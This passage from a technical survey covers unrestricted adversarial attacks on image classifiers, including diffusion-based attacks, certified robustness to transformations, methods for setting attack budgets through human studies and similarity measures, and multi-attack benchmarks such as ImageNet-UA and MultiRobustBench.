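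Other attackers start from a photograph. They convert it into a latent, the compressed representation in which many diffusion models work, then add noise and change the noisy latent before the model removes the noise. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, keep this change within a fixed distance $\epsilon$. The limit is exact only for the latent, and they found that even slight changes could make the finished image drift from the original in meaning. To reduce the drift, they first fine-tune the diffusion model on the single photograph under attack, which makes the model more likely to reproduce it.

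#### Results against defended networks

In Huang and Tang's tests, their generated images fooled the two adversarially trained networks 57.6% and 48.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% and 19.0% for PGD. They also tested defences that clean up an image before classification, including DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure lowered the success rate of PGD by 51.2 percentage points and that of the generated images by 18.7. If both attacks started from the success rates listed for an undefended network, about 75% of the generated images still fooled the network after purification, compared with 43% of the PGD images.

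A likely reason is that the purifier moves an image towards the distribution a diffusion model has learned, and a diffusion model's output is already close to that distribution. PGD noise is not close to it, so the purifier removes much of the noise. The test didn't adapt either attack to the purifier, so an attacker who optimised PGD through DiffPure might do considerably better than these figures suggest.

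The most damaging recent result comes from an attack that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds five steps' worth of noise to a photograph's latent and removes it step by step. Before the first step and after each one, the attacker tries small random changes to the latent and estimates which way to move it from whether the probability of the most likely wrong class rises. This takes up to 120 queries on each of the six occasions, or at most 720 per image. In the strongest version, the attacker also uses five more queries to check which wrong class is currently the most likely, and steers the diffusion model towards it.

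Chen and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 photographs and four Inception networks with adversarial training:

| Attack | Access to the defended network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.2% |
| DiffAttack | None, made on other networks | 43.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best version | None, made on other networks | 16.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, unguided | Output probabilities | 9.6% |
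| Chen and colleagues, guided | Output probabilities | 5.5% |

Each change to the latent is at most 0.1 per number, but the changes accumulate over six rounds, and the steps between them transform the result. Guidance also moves the images further from real photographs, raising a standard measure of that distance from 59.2 to 67.8. The unattacked images scored 57.8. Chen and colleagues warn that guidance can add features of the wrong class, in which case the original label may no longer hold.

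These results are strong evidence that the four networks are not robust to natural-looking changes, but weaker evidence about today's l_p defences. The networks are older and belong to the same line as those in Huang and Tang's test. The developers of three of them trained on adversarial examples made on other networks, mainly to resist attackers without direct access to the network. The comparison also includes no l_p attack with the same number of queries, so a simple pixel attack might have defeated the four networks too.

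### Exact budgets and certificates

A claim such as "robust to rotations of up to 30°" is as precise as a claim of robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, and other researchers can refute it in the same way. Similar claims are possible for bounded warps, colour maps, Wasserstein changes, JPEG weights and patches, and also for fog, snow and Gabor noise if the claim specifies the program that generates them. They aren't possible for Xiao and colleagues' original warp, the rain attack or most diffusion attacks, because a penalty or guidance scale doesn't define which images the attacker may use. These attacks can still produce a convincing counterexample, but withstanding one shows only that a defence survived a particular search, not that it is robust to a defined set of changes.

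An exact budget also makes certification possible. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) extended randomized smoothing from pixel noise to transformations. The smoothed classifier applies the transformation with random settings to many copies of the image and takes a vote. Brightness is an easy case because raising it by 10 levels and then by 20 is the same as raising it by 30, apart from clipping. An attacker's change therefore only shifts the random settings, and the argument behind the l_2 certificate still applies. Certain blurs combine in a similar way.

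Rotations are harder, because each one blends neighbouring pixels, and turning an image by 10° and then by 20° differs slightly from turning it by 30° once. Li and colleagues therefore check many closely spaced angles and prove a limit on how much the image can change between them. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% accuracy against every rotation of up to 30° in either direction. A different ImageNet network, which Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, kept 61.06% accuracy when a grid search tried rotations alone. Unlike the certificate, that search covered only every second degree and not the angles in between.

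| Family | Parameters | Budget | Search | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | One angle, two distances | Exact | Grid | 775 forward passes per image | Dependence on position and orientation |
| Smooth warp | One displacement per pixel | Exact in Elastic; penalty only in the 2018 attack | Gradient | Many forward and backward passes | Dependence on precise outlines |
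| Colour map | New colours at grid points | Exact in ReColorAdv; plausibility rules in ColorFool | Gradient, or random trials | Similar to PGD for the gradient version | Dependence on particular colours |
| Wasserstein | Amounts of brightness to move | Exact | PGD with approximate projection | Higher than PGD, because of the projection | Weakness to small local movements |
| JPEG | Weights of wave patterns | Exact | PGD | PGD plus decoding | Weakness to patterns across whole blocks |
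| Fog, snow, Gabor noise | Settings of a drawing program | Exact for the program | Gradient | PGD plus drawing | Weakness when something partly covers the scene |
| Rain on vision-language models | Drops and light sources | Penalties and loose limits | CMA-ES | Many drawings and queries, no gradients in the second stage | Errors under combined changes in weather and light |
| Group-sparse | Pixel changes in groups | Exact per pixel; penalty on groups | ADMM | Many forward and backward passes | Regions that the classifier relies on most |
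| Printed patch | Colours inside a mask | Exact area | Gradient, averaged over views | High if the search simulates many views | Whether a small object can override the rest |
| Diffusion | Latent, starting noise or steering | None on the finished image | Gradient or queries | Up to 3,000 denoising steps, or about 720 queries | Errors on natural-looking images far from any l_p ball |

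## How large a structured distortion may be

An exact budget defines which images an attacker may use, but those images may no longer match their labels. If simulated snow buries a dog, a classifier that stops outputting "dog" has made no mistake. An evaluator therefore needs a limit within which the true label still applies, and the settings of structured attacks have no common unit. In the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of structured attacks on ImageNet classifiers, Kang and colleagues use medium budgets of 0.25 for pixel movement in Elastic, 15 for snowflake brightness in Snow, and 3/255 for wave-pattern weights in JPEG. Nobody can tell from these numbers which attack alters a picture most.

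### Why an l_p distance cannot set the limit

One solution would be to measure how far each altered image is from its original in l_2 or l_infinity and apply a single cutoff. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people still see the original label in images that are close by such a measure. They recruited 399 people online, and each labelled 25 images by choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images with changes of about the same l_p size meant to mislead people as well. The networks were Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models.

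The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Size of the change | Dataset | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of pixels on average, by any amount | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity distance of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. Participants rated their confidence in their answers to these images at 4.19 out of 5, so most of the digits had probably turned into other digits. For the CIFAR-10 images meant to mislead people, confidence was only about 3, so many of those pictures had probably become hard to recognise without clearly turning into something else.

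On CIFAR-10, the l_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget, and the l_infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual budget. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, so their results do not show that the usual budgets allow label changes. Structured attacks, however, need much larger budgets. Sharif and colleagues calculated l_2 distances of at least 15.83 for two rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that Engstrom and colleagues had published, yet people can easily recognise the dog and the horse in them. An l_2 cutoff of 6 would exclude these harmless changes but admit images that people mislabel 43% of the time.

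Other norms don't solve the problem. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report from a behavioural study that no pixel p-norm fits human perception, and that the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance doesn't either. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel p-norms in their attacks.

### Label changes inside the ball

If the true label changes somewhere inside an l_p ball, a classifier that keeps its original answer there is wrong, but the usual score counts it as robust. Goodfellow's (2018) lecture slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, list pairs of MNIST digits that are close together but have different labels. In one pair, a 7 and a 9 are 19.9 apart in l_1 and 3.21 in l_2.

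The image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each in l_2. That is within the l_2 budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh used for MNIST, so a classifier robust on both digits would have to label the image as both a 7 and a 9. The same conflict arises narrowly with their l_1 budget of 10, because the halfway image is 9.95 from each digit. It doesn't arise with their l_infinity budget of 0.3, because the halfway image is about 0.5 from each. Goodfellow also considers l_infinity better than some other norms at preserving labels.

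This pair is unusually close, so conflicts of this kind probably have little effect on the average score. But they can make perfect robust accuracy at a fixed radius impossible. Such accuracy would also be undesirable if the ball contained clear examples of another class. Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it teaches the network to give the original label throughout the ball. Sharif and colleagues warn that this may train networks to classify images differently from people.

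A fixed radius is therefore a convention that suits some images better than others. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each image, but doing this for many images would require an automatic method. Structured budgets have the same weakness, since fog that leaves a bus clearly visible may hide a small bird.

### Asking people for the label

The most direct test of a structured budget is to show people the attacked images and ask what is in them. Kang and colleagues did this for the eight main attacks in ImageNet-UA, to check that the medium budgets preserved the images' content. Four people judged each image, and the majority answer counted. They could choose a class or mark the image as too corrupted, but were instructed to use the second option only when necessary.

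| Images | Correct label | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel (coarser blocks) | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood (rings like wood grain) | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 80.2% | 16.0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per attack. At that sample size, chance could move a figure near 92% by more than two percentage points in either direction, so most of the differences between attacks could be random. Glitch is a clear exception. People failed to identify the correct label about 15 points more often than on unaltered images, so some of the answers counted as errors under Glitch should not count against a classifier. But such cases can't explain most of the failures,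 because the best network in the paper's main comparison classified only 23.8% of the Glitch images correctly.

The check covers only the medium budgets. The benchmark also has a high level, where the Elastic and JPEG budgets are twice as large. Images distorted at that level may no longer match their labels, even if the check gives a good result at the medium level.

The same attack may barely alter an image when the target network is undefended but distort it heavily when the network is robust. In a summary of the first version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues point out that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against strong defences. People who check images made against a weak network can therefore approve a budget that, against a strong one, distorts images so much that their labels no longer apply.

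### Asking people whether an image looks altered

Some researchers require more than a surviving label. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered image that meets three conditions, where the alteration is not one that an l_p limit on the pixels defines:

- Most people give it the same label as the original.
- The model gives it a different label, although it classified the original correctly.
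- People's average rating of how real it looks differs from that of unaltered images by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$.

To test the last condition, Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online and screened them for colour blindness and for understanding of the task. Each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), plus six images as attention checks. The attacked images came from three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks, all aimed at a ResNet-50 with l_infinity adversarial training. The 346 people who completed the study gave 34,600 ratings.

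An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because it could miss a difference between real and attacked images if there were too few raters. Fazlija and colleagues instead required evidence that the average ratings differed by less than 0.2.

| Attack | Raters | Attack success | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
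| cAdv (colour) | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF (colour) | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. Even AdvPP, the least noticeable, had a gap of 1.11. The study measures detection by average rating rather than by the share of images people spotted, but an average near −1.7 means most ratings must have been "definitely modified".

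The 0.2 tolerance has a weak basis. Fazlija and colleagues derived it by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 raters from their data and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied. It therefore reflects sampling variation, not how large a difference would matter to an attacker or a victim. The gaps are so large, though, that a considerably looser tolerance would have given the same result. The raters had just been taught what alterations look like and were searching for them, so unsuspecting people might notice fewer.

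The label condition is the essential one for a sanity check. A recoloured photograph that everyone recognises as edited can still expose a classifier's weakness, and many real attackers do not need to hide their changes. The SCOOTER raters judged only whether images looked altered and did not name the objects in them, so their ratings can't show whether the original labels still apply. That uncertainty is a particular concern for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

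### Automatic measures of similarity

Human studies cost money (about £215 per attack with the SCOOTER protocol), so researchers often use a formula instead. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images through small windows. For each window it calculates

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightnesses of the two windows, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are their variances, $\sigma_{xx'}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

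SSIM is sensitive to patterns that l_2 distance does not capture. In an experiment by Sharif and colleagues, every attacked image was at an l_2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. People correctly labelled 89% of the attacked images when the attack started from an altered image with high SSIM, and 57% when it started from one with low SSIM.

But SSIM handles small movements badly. When the stripes in the earlier example shift by one pixel, the average and variance of each window stay about the same but the covariance changes sign, so the score is close to −1. The blank grey square has no variance and scores about 0, so it is closer to the original by SSIM too. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36 for the rotated and shifted horse.

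An attacker can also change an image's content while keeping its SSIM score high. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors, the SSIM between the images was 0.95, but adding uniform noise to the original gave an SSIM of 0.87. A minimum SSIM of 0.9 would therefore allow the face swap but reject the noise.

Learned perceptual distance, LPIPS, compares images inside a neural network that has learned to classify photographs. It adds up the differences between the network's internal responses to the two images:

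$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \phi_l(x')_{hw}\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the normalised response of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Perceptual adversarial training is a defence that uses a distance of this kind to limit the distortions it trains on.

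LPIPS relies on a neural network, the kind of model that adversarial examples fool. Its formula is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to find an image that barely changes the network's responses but looks different to a person. An attacker can also make a change that people hardly see but that LPIPS scores as large. Sharif and colleagues note that adversarial examples attracted interest partly because they contradict the expectation that networks represent similar-looking images in similar ways.

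Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with their human ratings. For SemanticAdv, the best measure had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. SSIM was the worst, at 0.07. For each of the other five attacks, no measure, including LPIPS, exceeded 0.27.

Noise in the ratings may be part of the reason. NCF produced so many images that each had fewer than two ratings on average, and nearly all the ratings were low, so there was little variation for a measure to predict. But the AdvPP images had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation was still only 0.10. The ratings also concern whether an image looks altered, so a measure that predicts them poorly might still predict whether the original label applies.

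Measures that compare whole collections of images were no more reliable. On the Fréchet distance, a common measure of this kind, NCF scored best of the six attacks, although people rated its images the least realistic. The AI model GPT-4o did better as a rough screen, rating 95% of the NCF images as altered, but only 29% of the AdvPP images.

### Calibrating against trained networks

Kang and colleagues set the budgets in the first version of ImageNet-UA according to how well a network performs after training on the attack itself. Their smallest budget is the largest one at which such a network, under attack, is about as accurate as an ordinary network on unaltered images. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, this meant an accuracy within 3 percentage points of 87%. Their largest budget is the smallest one that either reduces the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that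 confuse people. For CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, they raised the 25% threshold to 40%.

They tried budgets between these limits, doubling the budget at each step. For Gabor noise, this gave ten budgets from 6.25 to 3,200. They kept the six at which the accuracy of networks trained against the attack best matched the corresponding accuracies for l_infinity attacks, which makes scores for different attacks easier to compare.

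The range of budgets needs to be wide because the best defence at one budget may not be the best at another. Suppose one network has 80% accuracy under a weak warp and 10% under a strong one, while another has 70% and 50%. An evaluator who tests only the weak warp will prefer the first network. Kang and colleagues observed a similar problem with a ResNet-50 trained on l_2 attacks, which seemed to resist small Elastic warps well until larger ones showed that its l_2 robustness had not carried over. They warn that too narrow a range can reverse conclusions about robustness.

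Calibration finds budgets that distinguish between defences, but it doesn't find the point at which people can no longer identify the label. A network may learn to classify images under a particular fog pattern better than people can, so its accuracy stays high after the label has gone for a human viewer. This is why the rule needs its clause about confusing people. For another attack, adversarial training may work so poorly that accuracy falls below 25% while people still recognise everything. The rule then excludes larger budgets that would be fair tests.

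### A procedure for setting budgets

No single method is enough, but an evaluator can combine them:

1. Choose at least three budgets for each attack. Start where networks trained on the attack lose almost no accuracy, and double the budget until people begin to lose the label.
2. Run the attack on the defence under test at every budget. Mix a random sample of the images that fooled it with unaltered ones, and ask several people to name the object in each, with "cannot tell" as an option.
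3. Report the share of successful attacks that lost the true label, and do not count them as the classifier's errors. If the share is much higher than for unaltered images, treat the budget as too large.
4. Give the average and largest l_2 and l_infinity distances from the original beside every robust accuracy.

The second step samples from successful attacks because a sample of all attacked images can understate the share of successes that are invalid. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 40% of images and makes 20% of all images unrecognisable to people. If the classifier fails on every unrecognisable image, half of the attack's successes are invalid.

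The distances in the last step let readers compare a structured attack with an l_p attack of the same size, but they can't show whether the perturbed input still belongs to its original class. They should be measured after clipping and only for successful attacks, to avoid the mismatched averages of the nuclear-norm experiments.

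## Benchmarks that run many attacks

A battery is a set of different kinds of attacks that an evaluator runs on the same defence. Several groups have published batteries so that others can compare defences without choosing the attacks themselves. Most defences score poorly on them, but the score depends on whether the designers average over the attacks or count only the most successful one.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

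*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no fixed list of attacks. A defender's classifier could label a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident mistake would break it. Attackers had complete access to the defence and could submit any picture, as long as all the human judges agreed on whether it showed a bird or a bicycle. To prevent defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

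The open stage was to begin only after someone had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. One was Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts. The other two made small changes to the image without direct access to gradients. SPSA, limited to an l_infinity ball, estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs on slightly different images. The Boundary attack, limited to an l_2 ball, moves along the border between the two answers and needs only the classifier's decisions.

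Brown and colleagues expected some entries to beat these attacks without being robust, and they wrote one to prove it. Their "defence" adds random noise to each image and rounds the classifier's outputs to exactly 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary, so the Boundary attack cannot follow it, and the rounding removes the small differences in output that SPSA needs. This stopped both attacks completely, but it doesn't help against the grid search, which finds its examples by brute force.

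In the warm-up results on the project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a network with ordinary training kept 92.2% accuracy on the rotated and shifted images, but only 1.6% under SPSA and 4.0% under the Boundary attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three. These accuracies are at 80% coverage, meaning a classifier may decline to answer for a fifth of the images. According to the page, the organisers are verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's listing of the project, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, dates the last change to the code to September 2020, so the full contest probably never began.

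The perfect score covers 2,100 attacked images in a two-class task. It is good evidence that adversarial training can handle those three attacks, but only the open stage would have tested the entry against people free to look for its weaknesses.

### The first version of ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues also used a fixed list of attacks in ImageNet-UA, but each attack optimises its changes against the network being tested. The first version has six attacks (l_1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) and runs each at six budgets. They ask developers not to train on these attacks, so that the score measures robustness to attacks the defence was not trained on.

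For one attack $A$ and a model $M$, the score is called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's accuracies at the six budgets. The denominator is the sum of $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)$, the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at each budget with a specialist, a model adversarially trained on attack $A$ itself. A model whose average accuracy matches the specialists' therefore has a UAR of 100, even if it misclassifies some images. The specialists averaged 74.9% under Fog and 59.4% under JPEG, so a UAR of 50 corresponds to an average accuracy of 37.5% under Fog and 29.7% under JPEG. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the six UARs.

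Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight kinds of attack at different budgets. The table shows the networks they trained on l_infinity attacks.

| Training budget (out of 255) | Unaltered images | UAR against l_infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
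| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The l_infinity score and the mean score over the unforeseen attacks both rise as the budget increases to 4. Raising the budget from 8 to 32 lifts the l_infinity score from 82.6 to 88.1 but cuts the mean over the unforeseen attacks from 42.2 to 31.8. An evaluator who ran only l_infinity attacks would therefore prefer the network that is weaker on average against the unforeseen attacks.

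Accuracy on unaltered images also falls by nine points between those two budgets, which could explain part of the drop but probably not most of it. A network trained on l_2 attacks with the largest budget was even less accurate on unaltered images, at 68.3%, and still had an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training with large l_infinity budgets fits the network closely to l_infinity changes at the expense of others.

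The best l_2-trained network reached an mUAR of 50.7. Training on l_infinity and l_2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the mUAR only to 50.9. Adding a second attack to the training could also make a network less robust to the first. The UAR against Elastic warps was 91 for a network trained on them alone and 43 for one also trained on l_infinity attacks at a budget of 16.

### The second version

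The 2023 version has a simpler score. Kang and colleagues chose eight core attacks, fixed a medium budget for each, and averaged the accuracies without dividing by those of specialists:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, M).$$

They also released eleven other attacks for developers to tune defences on, so that the core attacks stay unseen. The next table shows some results on the full set of ImageNet classes. The l_infinity column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

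| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered | l_infinity | UA2 | Worst core attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
| ViT-base | l_infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base | l_infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
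| ResNet-50 | l_2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 | l_infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG and Kaleidoscope) |

ConvNeXt-base has the highest l_infinity score in the table, 58.0%. Its accuracies under the core attacks are 47.9% for Wood, 39.0% for JPEG, 30.2% for Snow, 23.8% for Elastic, 12.9% for Glitch, 12.8% for Gabor, 9.7% for Pixel and 2.5% for Kaleidoscope, an average of 22.3%. Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons rarely stopped people from naming the object at this budget, so nearly all of the network's errors under this attack are real.

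The score of DINOv2, the top network, may be too high. It had no adversarial training, yet it kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% when Kang and colleagues tried two of the stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The core attacks also rely on PGD, so they may also have missed errors, and the ViT-base that scored two points lower could be more robust than DINOv2.

A good l_p score is still some evidence of robustness to other attacks. Among adversarially trained networks, those with higher l_p robustness tended to have a higher UA2. Training a ResNet-50 on l_infinity attacks raised its UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%, and training it on l_2 attacks raised it to 13.9%. UA2 also rose with the l_infinity training budget, from 6.4% at 2/255 to 7.9% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255. This is compatible with the first version, where the decline began only above 8/255. However, ConvNeXt-V2-large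 has an l_infinity score of zero and almost twice the UA2 of the l_infinity-trained ResNet-50.

These rankings depend on optimising the attack settings. With random settings for the core attacks, the ordinary ResNet-50, which has no defence, averaged 55.2%, ahead of the l_2-trained network at 43.2% and the l_infinity-trained one at 40.6%. Optimising the settings moved the ordinary network from first place to last.

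### Average accuracy and union accuracy

ConvNeXt-base's average of 22.3% and its worst result of 2.5% answer different questions, and neither is its union accuracy. The difference is easiest to see with a few images. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on a classifier that gets all four of these images right when nobody alters them:

| Image | Warp | Fog | Colour | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
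| Dog | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Frog | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Ship | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Truck | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Average accuracy is 75%, and so is accuracy under the worst single attack. But an attacker who can pick the best attack for each image fools the classifier on three of the four, so union accuracy is 25%. If a second classifier failed only on the dog, under all three attacks, its average and union accuracy would both be 75%.

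Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the worst attack, so for ConvNeXt-base it is at most 2.5% over the eight core attacks. The published averages cannot narrow this range further because they do not record which attacks fooled which images.

Average accuracy is the right forecast if attackers choose among the methods at random, with the weights the average assumes. UA2 weights every core attack equally, although nobody knows how often real attackers would use coloured polygons or wood grain. Union accuracy suits an attacker who can try every attack and keep whatever works. It may overstate the danger from someone who has only one attempt or cannot see the classifier's outputs.

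The two measures also respond differently when evaluators add attacks. If Kang and colleagues added a ninth attack under which ConvNeXt-base kept 80% accuracy, its average would rise from 22.3% to 28.8%, although the network had not improved. Union accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Without improving the network, a developer can therefore raise its average accuracy by choosing mild attacks, but can raise its union accuracy only by leaving out severe ones.

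### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench*, a leaderboard that reports both average and worst-case results. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including l_p changes, warps, colour changes, JPEG changes, and changes limited by the learned perceptual distance LPIPS. With 20 strengths of each type, this made 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations.

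Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, compares a model $h$ with the best known model for each attack $P$ at each strength:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any model could reach under that attack, which Dai and colleagues approximate by adversarial training. The ratio resembles UAR, but UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, which gives weak attacks more weight. Suppose a defence keeps 80% accuracy under a small warp and 5% under a large one, while models trained against each warp keep 80% and 10%. UAR divides 85 by 90 to give about 94, so the defence's failure under the large warp barely lowers the score. The separate ratios are 100 and 50, so $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}$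 is 75 and $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}$ is 50.

A second score, the stability constant, measures how suddenly a defence fails just beyond the attacks its developers trained it on. It is the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between a training attack and a similar one. If a network trained at an l_2 radius of 0.50 has 70% accuracy there and 69% at 0.51, the value for that pair is 0.01/0.01, or 1. If accuracy instead drops to 40% at 0.51, the value is 30. A high constant means that accuracy could be much lower than expected if the developers slightly misjudge the attacker's budget.

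Dai and colleagues found that defences had improved on average, but that all 16 models did worse than random guessing in the worst case. A model can do worse than random guessing because an attacker who knows the classifier can keep changing an image until the answer is wrong, while changing the image has no effect on a random guess. The result also depends on how severe the strongest attacks in the battery are, since adding a more severe attack can lower a worst-case score but never raise it. The finding is therefore alarming only to the extent that people could still recognise the images under the attack that caused the errors.

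These benchmarks also separate defences by how much their developers knew about the test attacks. A developer with full knowledge trains on all the attacks in the test, one with partial knowledge trains on some of them, and one with no knowledge trains on other attacks or on no attacks. Equal scores against 20 known attacks and 20 unknown ones are therefore different achievements.

### Chains of attacks

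Union accuracy allows the attacker many methods but only one per image. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker apply several in a row. Their composite attack chains changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with a rotation and l_infinity noise. If $\pi$ is the order of the $n$ steps, the result is

$$x' = A_{\pi(n)}(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))).$$

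Each step has its own exact budget, an interval for its setting, and the attacker tunes the setting by PGD.

The order of the attacks affects the result. If a pixel has the value 0.4, adding 0.2 to its brightness and then multiplying by 1.5 for contrast gives 0.9. Reversing the steps gives 0.8. Six attacks can be ordered in 720 ways, too many to try for every image, so Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to search for a good order. They keep a table of weights, with a row for each position in the chain and a column for each attack. At every position, they blend the results of all the attacks according to the weights, producing an image that no single order would give. The gradient of the loss shows which weights to raise. After each update, they rescale the table until every row and column adds up to 1, then read off an order from the largest weights.

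This learned order raised the attack's success rate over a random order by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Hsiung and colleagues then trained networks on the composite attacks. These networks had 30% to 60% higher robust accuracy on average than other adversarially trained networks under the colour and rotation attacks, and 15% to 22% higher when the chain included all six steps. The training covered the attacks in the test, so the result shows that a network can learn to resist such chains but does not show that it will resist new ones.

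A chain in which every step can be set to "no change" includes each of its single attacks as a special case. If the search were perfect, accuracy under the chain could therefore never exceed union accuracy over the single attacks. It can be much lower, as Tramèr and Boneh found on a smaller scale when they split a budget between two attacks. But the distortions also accumulate, so an image may be recognisable after a rotation, a colour shift or a loss of contrast alone, but not after all three. Checking each step separately therefore does not establish that the label is still correct after the whole chain.

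Dai and colleagues have a different criticism of the benchmark that Hsiung and colleagues built on these attacks. A rotation or hue shift applies one setting to the whole image, so it is weaker than a warp or colour map that can treat each pixel or colour separately. Dai and colleagues therefore doubt that its scores reflect robustness to many attacks in general.

### Defences trained for many attacks

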